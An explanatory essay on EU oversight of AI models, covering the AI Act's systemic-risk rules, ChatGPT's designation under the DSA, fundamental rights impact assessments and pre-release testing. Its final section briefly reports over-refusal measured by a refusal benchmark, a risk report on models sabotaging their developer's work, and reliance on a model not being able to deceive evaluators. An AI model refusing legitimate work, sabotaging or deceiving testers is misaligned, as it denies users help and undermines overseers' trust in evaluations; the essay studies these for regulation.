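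In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to EU leaders, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. According to Uuk's summary, the groups warn that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they call for the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The groups campaign for stricter enforcement, but they are right that these duties rest on providers' declarations. Tarnholm, for example, calculates its own compute, chooses its own risk tiers and writes its own Model Report.

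Compute is the clearest example of the problem. If Tarnholm reported 9 × 10^24 operations instead of 3 × 10^25, its model would appear to fall below the threshold for the heavier duties. Officials could compare the claim with the model's size and performance, and ask Tarnholm for its hardware records, but they would first need a reason to suspect the figure. An employee or a company that builds on the model might give them one, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for such companies.

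The AI Office is also considering "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. They could see unreleased models, internal incident records and perhaps test results left out of the final report. An embedded evaluator at Tarnholm might have learned of the failed biology test as soon as it happened.

This idea is still under discussion. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027. Its questions include which evaluators should count as qualified, how long they should stay, what they may publish, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings.

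## Can rules written for platforms be applied to AI models?

ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The rules fit its search function fairly well, but it is less clear how they apply to ordinary conversations or to the model that produces the answers.

### Can a user threshold trigger a check before release?

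The designation depends on a count of users. OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million is its own monthly average of EU users of ChatGPT's search function over the six months to the end of March 2026, as Search Engine Journal reports. That is about three and a half times the DSA's threshold of 45 million. The duties nevertheless begin long after the launches:

| Date | Event | Months since ChatGPT's launch | Months since the search function's launch |
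|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | 0 | – |
| October 2024 | OpenAI adds the search function | 23 | 0 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI reports about 120 million EU search users | 35 | 12 |
| 31 August 2026 | The Commission designates ChatGPT | 45 | 22 |
| January 2027 | The special duties begin | 50 | 27 |

The Commission could have moved faster, since it took ten months to act on a figure that was already far above the threshold. But OpenAI averages its users over six months, and a designated service has another four months to comply, so even an instantly successful service would normally operate for about ten months before the duties began. Lowering the threshold would shorten this delay, but no threshold based on users can trigger a check before a service's first release, because the service has no users yet.

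The DSA could still lead to checks on later models. From January 2027, OpenAI must carry out an ad hoc risk assessment before it deploys any function in ChatGPT that is likely to have a critical impact on the service's systemic risks, in the DSA's sense. Replacing the model behind the chatbot could count as deploying such a function. If so, OpenAI would have to assess the new model's effects on ChatGPT before launch, but would not need official approval.

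This would give OpenAI a duty that smaller rivals don't have. A chatbot with 30 million EU users could adopt an equally capable model without any assessment under the DSA. Before the designation, MLex reported that such a move might significantly affect how quickly OpenAI updates ChatGPT's models, and asked how far the AI Act could restore equal conditions for competitors.

### What exactly did the Commission designate?

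According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts, including by searching the web. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT's search function does this, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines in its transparency reports since 2024.

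The DSA is hard to apply to a chatbot because one conversation can move in and out of search. Suppose a voter asks ChatGPT who is standing in a local election and then asks whom to vote for. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the first request should fall under the DSA but the second may not. Yet the second answer could influence the vote more, and the same model may write both.

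Barata, an expert quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, objected before the designation that only some of ChatGPT's features are search in the strict sense. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, would count all ChatGPT users towards the threshold, because the chatbot itself determines when to search the web and, by an estimate they cite, does so for 46% of prompts. They also cite Recital 119 of the AI Act, which expressly mentions chatbots that search websites and combine the results with their existing knowledge.

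This is a good argument for counting everyone who might trigger a search, but it doesn't make every answer a search result. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that even without web access, ChatGPT retrieves information its model learned from the web in training. That stretches the definition of a search engine, because the model doesn't search any websites to produce such an answer and, as they acknowledge, the information can't be traced to specific sources.

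The Commission could have classified ChatGPT as a very large online platform instead, but that label fits worse. Platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users upload, and Stan argues that applying it to a chatbot would have implied that the model's output was somebody else's content. Lorente and Gardhouse think the label does suit custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users build and can share publicly. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. The legal category therefore depends on the service around the model, so the same model could fall under the search rules in one product, the platform rules in another and neither in a third.

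Whether OpenAI must assess the whole chatbot depends on how "related systems" in Article 34 is interpreted. Under Recital 84 of the DSA, companies should consider all the algorithmic systems that may contribute to a risk. It would be hard to assess the search function without the model, because the model helps select the sources and writes the answer. If it summarises three accurate web pages but invents a criminal record for a candidate, the error comes from the model.

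Conversations that involve no search are harder to include. A teenager might confide in ChatGPT about an eating disorder for months without triggering a search. The European Commission says newly designated services must assess risks to minors and mental well-being, but its announcement does not mention such conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine draw a comparison with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. That precedent favours excluding conversations without search, although Snapchat's messages pass between people, whereas OpenAI's model writes ChatGPT's replies.

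Even the broadest reading covers only ChatGPT and its related systems. If OpenAI sells the same model to a bank for its customer service, the DSA assessment of ChatGPT does not have to consider the bank's customers.

### What happens when both laws apply?

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, models built into very large platforms and search engines fall within the DSA's risk management rules. The corresponding duties in the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the model. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but cannot override its articles. Article 55, which contains the duties for models with systemic risk as the AI Act defines it, has no matching exemption.

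The presumption is meant to save companies from doing the same work twice. For example, if OpenAI had thoroughly assessed how ChatGPT might mislead voters, a second assessment of the same danger would add little. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, raises three concerns about it:

- It seems to assume that the platform developed the model itself.
- It assumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.
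- The risks listed in the DSA may also arise in smaller models, which can fall outside the AI Act's rules on systemic risk.

The first concern is the most serious. Suppose Fotomar, the invented photo-sharing network, adds a chatbot built on a model from Tarnholm, the hypothetical developer, and assesses the chatbot under the DSA. If this assessment also fulfilled Tarnholm's duties under the AI Act, Tarnholm could rely on the work of a customer that had never seen its training data. If it did not, the presumption would have no effect here, because Fotomar has no duties as the model's provider. The presumption therefore makes sense only when one company, or perhaps one corporate group, controls both the model and the service.

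The exception is also circular. The presumption ends only when somebody identifies a risk that the DSA does not cover, such as help with biological weapons, but a company that relies on the presumption might never test for that risk. The safer reading is that a developer must first look for all the risks the AI Act covers and may then reuse its DSA work where the two laws overlap.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that some dangers arise only from the combination of model and platform. Suppose a test finds that 2 in 100 of a chatbot's health answers are false. On a social network, users share each true answer once but each false one ten times, because the false ones are more surprising. Of 118 shared posts, 20 would then be false:

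20 ÷ (98 + 20) ≈ 17%

The model's developer would report an error rate of 2%, while people on the network would see 17%. Hacker and colleagues want companies to examine how AI changes the platform's existing risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and what new risks arise from combining them. The developer and the platform would have to share information to do this, but neither law clearly ensures that they will if they are separate companies.

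Other harms may escape both laws. A chatbot with 5 million EU users is too small for the DSA's special duties. If it tells voters the wrong election date, its developer might argue that the AI Act's systemic risk rules do not apply either, because such errors are not "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found error rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the more advanced GPT-4. If more advanced models make fewer errors, it is hard to argue that errors are specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues see only a narrow counterargument, that advanced models do more damage per error because they sound more convincing.

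It is also unclear which officials would investigate. According to Hacker and colleagues, the Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act would have left advance investigations of AI inside very large services to the Commission's DSA team. The final amendment put the AI Office in charge of these systems under the AI Act, so two Commission teams may examine the same chatbot under different laws.

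### How did "systemic risk" enter the AI Act?

The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI systems according to their use. Kutterer recounts that the Commission asked the developers of underlying models only to cooperate with the companies that built on them. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT's launch. It extended some of the rules for high-risk uses to general-purpose AI, but developers could avoid these rules by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms.

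The European Parliament went much further in June 2023. It wanted developers to look for and reduce their models' foreseeable dangers to health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with independent experts taking part. This would have applied to foundation models of any size, "foundation models" being an earlier name for much the same technology.

At the same time, some scholars proposed using the DSA. Vermeulen and Lemoine were exploring how the Commission could designate ChatGPT under it, and Kutterer cites an argument that the DSA was the right law for foundation models in general.

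The deal that negotiators reached on 8 December 2023 copied the DSA's structure, with basic duties for everyone and heavier ones for an upper tier, but did not put models under the DSA itself. The right to contest a classification came from the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the market power of the largest technology companies.

The main change was in how a company qualifies for the upper tier. The DSA bases this on the number of users, whereas the AI Act relies mainly on a model's capabilities and training compute. The negotiators considered compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations, a 100,000-fold range, before settling on 10^25.

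This change solved the timing problem that ChatGPT's designation illustrates. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, so the AI Act can impose duties before a model has any users. But it also changed the term's meaning from a service's reach to what the most advanced models can do, even if few people use them.

The negotiators adopted the concept before they could know whether it worked. The first platforms had submitted their DSA assessments only around the end of August 2023, and soon after the deal Kutterer observed that there was little experience of assessing systemic risks in technology.

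### Was it a good concept to borrow?

Kutterer accepts the two-tier structure but doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the risks of advanced models from those of ordinary ones. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a list of risks including disinformation, loss of privacy and the spread of weapons. Kutterer found that most of these risks had already appeared in smaller models. The new risk came from linking GPT-4 to other systems, which let it find risky alternatives to things its safeguards blocked.

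Hacker and colleagues conclude that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced models, so a harm could stop being systemic merely because better models had appeared, even if the old model was still in use and just as dangerous. The DSA has no such condition, and an old platform's risks count for as long as it remains very large. The AI Act's fixed compute threshold reduces the problem, because a model trained with more than 10^25 operations does not automatically lose its systemic-risk classification when competitors overtake it. But its provider could still argue that a particular harm is no longer specific to the most advanced models.

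Hacker and colleagues also criticise the AI Act's requirement of a significant impact on the EU market, which could exclude non-economic harms. Palumbo thinks this wording may make little practical difference, because both laws rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. Hacker and colleagues prefer a reading in which fundamental rights are part of that market. The restriction to the most advanced models is therefore the more important flaw.

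Their remedy is to decide what counts as a systemic risk separately from which developers must assess it, two decisions that the AI Act combines. Lawmakers could keep a compute threshold to spare small companies the cost of assessment, without implying that smaller models are harmless. The proposal is sensible because it would let the EU change the threshold without redefining systemic risk, and a developer above the threshold could no longer ignore large-scale discrimination on the ground that weaker models discriminate too.

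Palumbo sees the DSA and the AI Act as two versions of one regulatory approach. In both, a company must weigh values such as free expression and public security, choose safeguards and answer to the Commission. Palumbo also finds that both are weakened by the lack of an accepted theory of how digital technology damages social systems. A developer can count how often a model makes false claims about a candidate, but there is no agreed way to estimate from that count the damage to "civic discourse". Two competent assessors could therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

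*Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* (Palumbo, 2025) raises a constitutional objection to this vagueness. Under the EU's treaties and case law, the legislature must make the essential political choices itself. But OpenAI, for example, might have to decide whether ChatGPT may compare election candidates. Refusing would prevent some false claims but also deprive voters of useful information. OpenAI would make that choice and the Commission would review it, without a vote by an elected parliament.

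The objection applies to both laws, so it is no reason to prefer one to the other. It suggests that copying the DSA's open list of values into further duties for models would make the problem worse. More detailed guidance could reduce companies' discretion, but if the Commission writes it, the Commission will make many of the political choices instead of the companies.

Lorente and Gardhouse defend applying the DSA's approach to ChatGPT. They accept that the chatbot has no followers or reposts and that it writes a new answer each time. But it can tailor illegal instructions to a user's level of knowledge, and it gives one confident answer where a search engine would offer several sources to compare. They conclude that its risks differ in form but are comparably serious. This is a convincing case for regulating a chatbot with more than 100 million users, though it applies less well to a model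 that nobody has yet built into a product.

### Which parts of the DSA's method carry over?

How well the DSA's method of self-assessment and later correction would work for models depends largely on four differences:

| | Platform adding a function | Developer releasing a model | Does the method carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data before launch | Data on existing users | None for a first model; data from the predecessor for an upgrade | Fails for a first model; carries over with changes for an upgrade |
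| Control after release | The platform can switch the function off | The developer can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall downloaded copies | Carries over for hosted models; fails for downloadable ones |
| Who causes the harm | Mostly users, helped by the platform's design | The developer, companies that build on the model, and users | Carries over with changes |
| How often the product changes | Often, but many changes affect only one function | Often, and one change can affect every use | Carries over with changes |

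Before Fotomar launches a new tool, it knows how many of its users are minors and what its users post and report, so it can estimate how likely a harm is. A developer releasing its first model can test how severe the model's worst answers are, but it does not know whether customers will use the model mainly for homework, recruitment or medical advice. A developer upgrading a model can use conversations with the previous version to get some idea of what people will ask, as long as it respects their privacy. But these conversations are a poor guide to how people will use new abilities, because few people would have asked a chatbot that could not edit photos to undress somebody in one.

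The DSA relies heavily on correcting problems after release, which requires companies to keep control of their products. TikTok could withdraw its rewards programme and X could restrict Grok, and a developer can do the same with a model on its own servers. But if the developer publishes the weights and 10,000 people download them on the first day, those copies will remain in use even if the Commission makes it remove the download page. Because a bad assessment would then be much harder to correct, the check before release would have to be stricter than the DSA's. Kutterer notes that developers can also release models in stages. A company could first offer a model on its own servers for several months, study how people use it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. This would restore some of the evidence and control that the DSA's method depends on.

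Responsibility is also divided differently for AI models. Users write a platform's posts, but a developer's own model writes the output, and Kutterer points out that the developer deliberately selects the training data. The developer therefore has a weaker excuse for harmful content than a platform does, though it has less control over where the model is used. Hacker and colleagues describe platform risks as spreading horizontally among users and model risks as spreading vertically into the products that others build. The single-company assessment that Article 34 requires would miss part of that chain. The developer would have to assess what the model does across its likely uses, and each company building on it would have to assess its own product and report problems back.

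The speed of change creates a practical problem. ChatGPT had moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 by the time Lorente and Gardhouse wrote, just over three years after its launch, and developers also make smaller changes between numbered versions. Suppose a company updates its chatbot twice a month, and each full round of tests takes 20 business days:

24 updates × 20 days = 480 business days of testing a year

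That is almost twice the number of business days in a year. Several teams could work in parallel, but every update would still wait about a month, including fixes for dangerous faults. A yearly assessment, however, would miss most of the changes.

The DSA requires an extra assessment only for a function likely to have a critical impact. This principle suits AI models, but the DSA doesn't define "critical impact", which is a problem for a developer who would have to apply that threshold every few weeks. A workable rule would name the changes that always require a new assessment, such as a large rise in scores on tests of dangerous skills, or new access to people's email and bank accounts. A correction that makes a chatbot refuse more requests for sexual images of real people could be released the same day, without a new assessment.

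## Can effects on fundamental rights be assessed before release?

A developer can check some effects on fundamental rights before releasing a model, but most of them depend on how others later use it. Suppose a model guesses where people grew up from recordings of their voices. A mistake wastes a few minutes if a film company is using the model to sort voice samples, but could send a refugee back to a war if an asylum office is using it to check an applicant's story. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), gives a similar example of a seemingly preparatory task that can endanger the right to asylum. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know at release that any asylum office will use it.

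Some violations depend much less on context. A realistic sexual image of an identifiable person, made without consent, violates that person's rights whoever makes it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore added a ban to the AI Act, effective 2 December 2026. Providers may not release an AI system intended to make such images or child sexual abuse material. They also may not release one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ban does not require official approval, but a provider can hardly know whether its safeguards are adequate without testing them before release.

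A similar rule would not work for most rights. For example, employers may lawfully rank job applicants, and whether a ranking is discriminatory depends on the job, the applicants and the reasons for the result.

### Where does EU law require companies to consider rights?

Under the DSA, a very large service must assess harm to fundamental rights as one of four systemic risks. CMPF notes that this includes harm to media freedom and pluralism, so a search engine should consider whether its ranking hides smaller news outlets. The company can investigate this because it knows its service and who uses it.

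The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions fundamental rights, but the Code of Practice gives them less weight than the four risks it names, which include biological weapons and loss of control. A signatory must always analyse and test for those four, but must do so for risks to rights only if it believes they meet the Act's definition.

If a company puts discrimination on its list, it must deal with it as thoroughly as with weapons. But if the company decides that discrimination falls outside the definition, the Code does not require it to measure discrimination at all. The Code protects some rights indirectly, since tests for harmful manipulation also help protect people's freedom to form their own opinions. Tests for the four named risks do not cover ordinary bias in hiring or lending in this way.

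Third, Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers, not the model's developer, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

### Who must assess rights before using a system?

Article 27, which the compliance website RGPD reproduces in *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, covers three groups that use high-risk AI:

- public bodies;
- private organisations that provide public services;
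- companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

The first two groups do not need an assessment for AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Gill-Pedro (2025) recounts in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that the Commission's original proposal did not require any fundamental rights assessments. The European Parliament wanted to require them of everyone who used high-risk AI, but negotiators limited the duty mainly to the public sector.

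Suppose a public hospital wants to use an AI tool to rank applicants for nursing jobs. Before first using the tool, it must describe:

- how it hires nurses and what the tool will do in that process;
- how long and how often it will use the tool;
- which groups the tool is likely to affect, such as older nurses or those who trained abroad;
- the specific harm these groups might suffer, taking into account the information from the tool's provider;
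- how staff will oversee the tool;
- what the hospital will do if harm occurs, including who is responsible and how applicants can complain.

The hospital must update this information when it changes. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the tool's provider. This saves work but could defeat the purpose of the assessment if the provider knows little about the hospital.

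The hospital must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that supervises AI systems on the market. Article 27 does not require official approval or a waiting period, and it sets no level of risk at which the hospital must give up the tool. The DSA is similar in these respects.

Deployers must comply from 2 December 2027. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the questionnaire they will have to complete. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questions follow the structure of Article 27, and a draft explanatory notice covers who must complete an assessment, when they must do so, and how the assessment relates to the provider's duties. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is recruiting deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. The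 final version will also be available as an online tool.

This consultation meets one request from ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions. ENNHRI also wanted assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from people who do. Article 27 does not require this, nor does it require the hospital to consult nurses or publish its answers.

Gill-Pedro argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so a national authority may examine a system more thoroughly than the article requires, or decide not to use it. By contrast, EU countries can impose very few extra duties on the companies that sell these systems. If Gill-Pedro is right, public bodies could use their buying power to demand better evidence than the law requires.

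### What must the seller check?

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. One requirement is a risk management process that covers foreseeable dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. The provider checks the system for all its customers, whereas a fundamental rights impact assessment concerns one organisation's use of it. A provider may not sell a system that fails to meet the requirements, but Article 27, which governs the impact assessment, sets no standard that the results must meet.

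Providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves in seven of the eight areas of high-risk use listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including education, employment and law enforcement. According to the European Parliament and Council, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently involve outside assessment bodies. This count of areas does not show what share of systems an outside body will examine. High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the rules for those products, which can require an outside body.

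A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk, even if the system falls within one of the eight areas. This exemption covers systems that do not materially influence decisions, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system. FRA found that people interviewed about the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. If a provider wrongly uses the exemption, the system undergoes no conformity assessment, and customers may not realise that they should assess its effects on rights.

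The technical standard for this work was also unfinished in early 2026. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that the draft risk management standard covers fundamental rights and had yet to go through public consultation. Parliament and Council gave late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are also exempt until their design changes significantly. For example, a firm that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling new copies of the same version after the rules start without complying with them. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest.

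### Who can test a model that ranks job applicants?

Suppose Tarnholm, the hypothetical developer, releases its model in September 2027. In March 2028 a software firm starts selling a recruitment tool built on it. A supermarket chain and the public hospital both buy the tool.

Tarnholm can test for some forms of bias before any of this happens. It could take 1,000 invented CVs, make two versions of each that differ only in the date of birth, and ask the model to score them from 0 to 100. If the versions with the earlier date of birth score 3 points lower on average, that is good evidence that the model marks applicants down for being older.

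The effect on applicants depends on the employer's pass mark. Suppose scores in both age groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points. If the supermarket sets a mark that 50% of younger applicants reach, about 38% of equally qualified older applicants will reach it. If the hospital sets a mark that 10% of younger applicants reach, fewer than 6% of equally qualified older applicants will. Tarnholm can measure the 3-point gap but cannot know either pass mark.

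Tarnholm can also test whether the model leaks personal data. It could add the names and phone numbers of 1,000 invented people to the training data, then try to make the trained model reveal the numbers. If Tarnholm recovers 20 numbers, the model has memorised at least 2% of them. The rate for real people might be higher if their details appear on many websites.

The software firm and the employers have to answer other questions:

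| Concern | Tarnholm, before releasing the model | Software firm, before selling the tool | Employer, before using the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Does the score change if only the date of birth changes? | Do the firm's instructions, such as "find energetic people", widen the gap? | Who applies, and where is the pass mark? |
| Personal data | Does the model reveal details from its training data? | Does the tool keep each customer's data separate? | Which managers can see the results? |
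| Human oversight | Nothing to test yet | Can a recruiter see the reasons for a score and overrule it? | Do recruiters have time to question the ranking? |
| Complaints | Nothing to test yet | Does the tool keep the records needed to review a decision? | Can a rejected applicant get a person to look again? |

Article 27 of the AI Act requires the hospital to assess how its own use of the tool could affect fundamental rights. The supermarket does not have to do this, because it is a private employer that provides no public service. It must still obey laws on discrimination and data protection, and the AI Act requires it to arrange human oversight and keep records. But for most private employers, nobody has to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment when the effects on applicants first become clear.

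Tarnholm's duties as the developer also have a gap, because it could conclude that age bias is not a systemic risk under the AI Act. Only the software firm in this chain must check the tool before sale for risks to every customer's applicants.

To do this, the firm needs Tarnholm's help. Under the amended AI Act, the two companies must agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance Tarnholm will provide. This duty also covers general-purpose models released under an open-source licence, but not other free components. The firm could therefore ask for the results of the CV test, if Tarnholm ran it.

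If the supermarket adapts Tarnholm's ordinary chatbot to rank applicants instead of using the recruitment tool, the supermarket becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must carry out the conformity assessment itself. Tarnholm would normally have to explain the chatbot's known weaknesses and give the supermarket access for testing, but not if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Such a statement might deter some risky uses, but a customer who ignored it would have less information about the danger.

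Testing for bias can threaten privacy. To find out whether the tool disadvantages disabled applicants, an employer may need to know who is disabled. The 2026 amendment allows developers and deployers to use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including invented or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must protect the data, delete it afterwards and not share it. The ban on sharing could make it hard for the hospital, the software firm and Tarnholm to investigate together. The amendment does not require deployers such as the hospital, or model developers such as Tarnholm, to run these tests.

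### Do rights belong with the model or with its use?

Critics argue that the Code of Practice sidelines fundamental rights by making their assessment depend on how each company interprets a difficult definition. This criticism is strongest for discrimination, because a company can measure bias more easily than many forms of loss of control, yet has more freedom to leave bias out of its assessment. CMPF makes a related point about the AI Act's rules for models, which it considers largely detached from what happens once AI-generated content spreads.

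The opposing view is that rights checks belong at the stage of use. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that legal duties should be assigned according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. A developer controls the training data and built-in safeguards, while an organisation using the system controls who uses it, for what, and with what human checks. On this reasoning, the hospital should decide whether its recruiters can overrule a ranking, because Tarnholm has no influence over how they work. A general assessment by Tarnholm might also falsely reassure a hospital that plans a very different use.

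But under Teichmann's principle of control, the developer also has a share of the work. Only Tarnholm can change how it trains the model, and it can foresee that customers will use a general-purpose model to judge people. If 200 employers use tools built on the same biased model, many of them may reject an older applicant for the same reason. Each employer would see only its own applicants, so even 200 careful assessments could miss how widely the model excludes older people. This is a good reason to make developers test for common forms of bias, whether or not these count as a systemic risk under the AI Act.

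The disagreement arises partly because the AI Act has more than one purpose. Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act and the Challenge of Protecting Fundamental* (2026) presents a legal scholar's account of the Act as both product safety law and protection for fundamental rights. Product safety law works best when a manufacturer can test a product for a known purpose, so it suits a recruitment tool better than the general-purpose model inside it.

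### How well do such assessments work in practice?

The best available evidence, which predates the new duties, is discouraging. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) conducted 38 interviews with providers and deployers of potentially high-risk AI and with experts, focusing on uses in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical faults, and legal or business risks, and some also looked for bias.

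Interviewees often missed the right most relevant to their field. Nobody interviewed about employment mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation and the right to work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Awareness of discrimination had improved since a similar FRA study in 2020, but this did not necessarily lead to better assessments or safeguards.

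Many of those interviewed relied on human oversight to prevent harm. FRA warns that people tend to trust a system's output too much and may share its biases. If the hospital's recruiters approve 99 of every 100 rankings, the tool may be excellent, or the recruiters may not be checking carefully. The hospital could find out which by occasionally asking recruiters to judge applicants before they see the ranking.

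The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, when many participants were still waiting for guidance. The sample is too small to show how common these failings are, and the interviews cannot show how well Article 27 will work because the first compulsory assessments are not due until December 2027. But they do suggest that organisations will struggle if they receive only a broad instruction to consider rights. Some participants asked for templates and training, so the Commission's questionnaire may help.

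More detailed methods are appearing. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note prepared for EU-funded researchers, offers advice but is not official EU guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the note's method rates likelihood and severity separately for each right, on a four-level scale, and does not average across rights. This prevents a low risk to privacy from hiding a high risk of discrimination. A combined score can conceal a lot, as TikTok's broad rating of "Online Engagement Risks" under the DSA shows.

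*APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free tool for deployers from Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT, that rates four risk indicators for each affected right. Such tools can make assessments more consistent and help people consider rights they would otherwise forget, but they cannot supply missing evidence. If the hospital rates the likelihood of age discrimination as "low" without testing the recruitment tool, that rating is a guess, even though the form looks complete.

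FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough money and expertise. The AI Act gives equality bodies and similar authorities a right to obtain documents they need for their work. Since the 2026 amendment, they must request these documents through the market surveillance authority, which has to respond without undue delay. If a nurse complained, an equality body could read the hospital's assessment. It might have more difficulty investigating the supermarket, which would have no such assessment.

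## How much can tests before release reveal?

A test before release can show that a model is able to do something dangerous. Showing that a model is safe is much harder, because testers who find no danger may have asked the wrong questions, used the wrong tools or stopped too soon. A company that launches after tests find no danger, whether under the AI Act or the DSA, relies on the harder conclusion that its product is safe.

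### What are the main methods?

To assess models before release, developers mainly use benchmarks, expert attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, trials with human users, and structured safety arguments. Anthropic used all four for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026.

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that measures a skill, such as answering virology questions or breaking into a practice computer. Testers can easily repeat it and compare models. A low score is reassuring if the testers tried hard to bring the skill out. For biological risks, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes running automated tests on several versions of Mythos Preview, including one without safeguards, and recording the highest score.

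Benchmarks stop being informative once models score close to the maximum, as Mythos Preview did on many of the most objectively scored tests. Anthropic therefore relied more on trends in performance and on reports from its own staff, which it calls "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

Safety benchmarks measure behaviour rather than skill, for example how often a model refuses dangerous requests. A simple refusal rate can mislead, because a model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of biology prompts, instead uses a measure called Youden's J, which here amounts to:

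J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of legitimate requests refused

A model that refuses 80% of both dangerous and legitimate requests scores 0. One that refuses 60% of dangerous requests and 10% of legitimate ones scores 0.5. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in the study but scored close to zero. Grok 4.20 scored better than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often.

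In expert testing, often called red-teaming, specialists try to make the model do harm and adapt their approach to its answers. They can find dangers that a fixed list of questions would miss. Biologists who tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview found it strong at combining published knowledge but poor at judging which new plans were feasible. The results depend heavily on who does the testing, and Anthropic used only two experts for chemical weapons.

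In a controlled trial, some people use the model and others use only ordinary tools, and researchers compare how well the two groups do. This method comes closest to measuring what a model adds to a person's abilities, but it is slow. Anthropic ran its human trials and expert tests on an earlier version of Mythos Preview because these took so long, and used automated tests to check that the released version had similar abilities.

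A structured safety argument starts with a claim, such as "this model is very unlikely to sabotage its developer's work", and sets out the evidence and assumptions behind it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the sabotage risk from Anthropic's models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR.

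Such an argument shows reviewers which assumptions matter most, although it produces no new evidence. In its later risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic relies partly on its belief that the model is not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. If that belief is wrong, good results elsewhere in the report are much weaker evidence.

### Should safety tests decide which models face stricter rules?

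The AI Act mainly uses training compute to decide which models face its systemic-risk duties. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual trigger" that would combine tests of what a model can do with tests of its harmful tendencies. Vanschoren wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

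To limit costs, Vanschoren suggests two tiers:

1. Every general-purpose model takes fairly cheap tests of general ability, plus quick checks for manipulation and loss of control.
2. Models that score above a threshold, raise a red flag or are meant for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis take more expensive tests for specific dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

This would help catch a small model that another company distils from Tarnholm's, because its test scores would reveal skills that its training compute does not.

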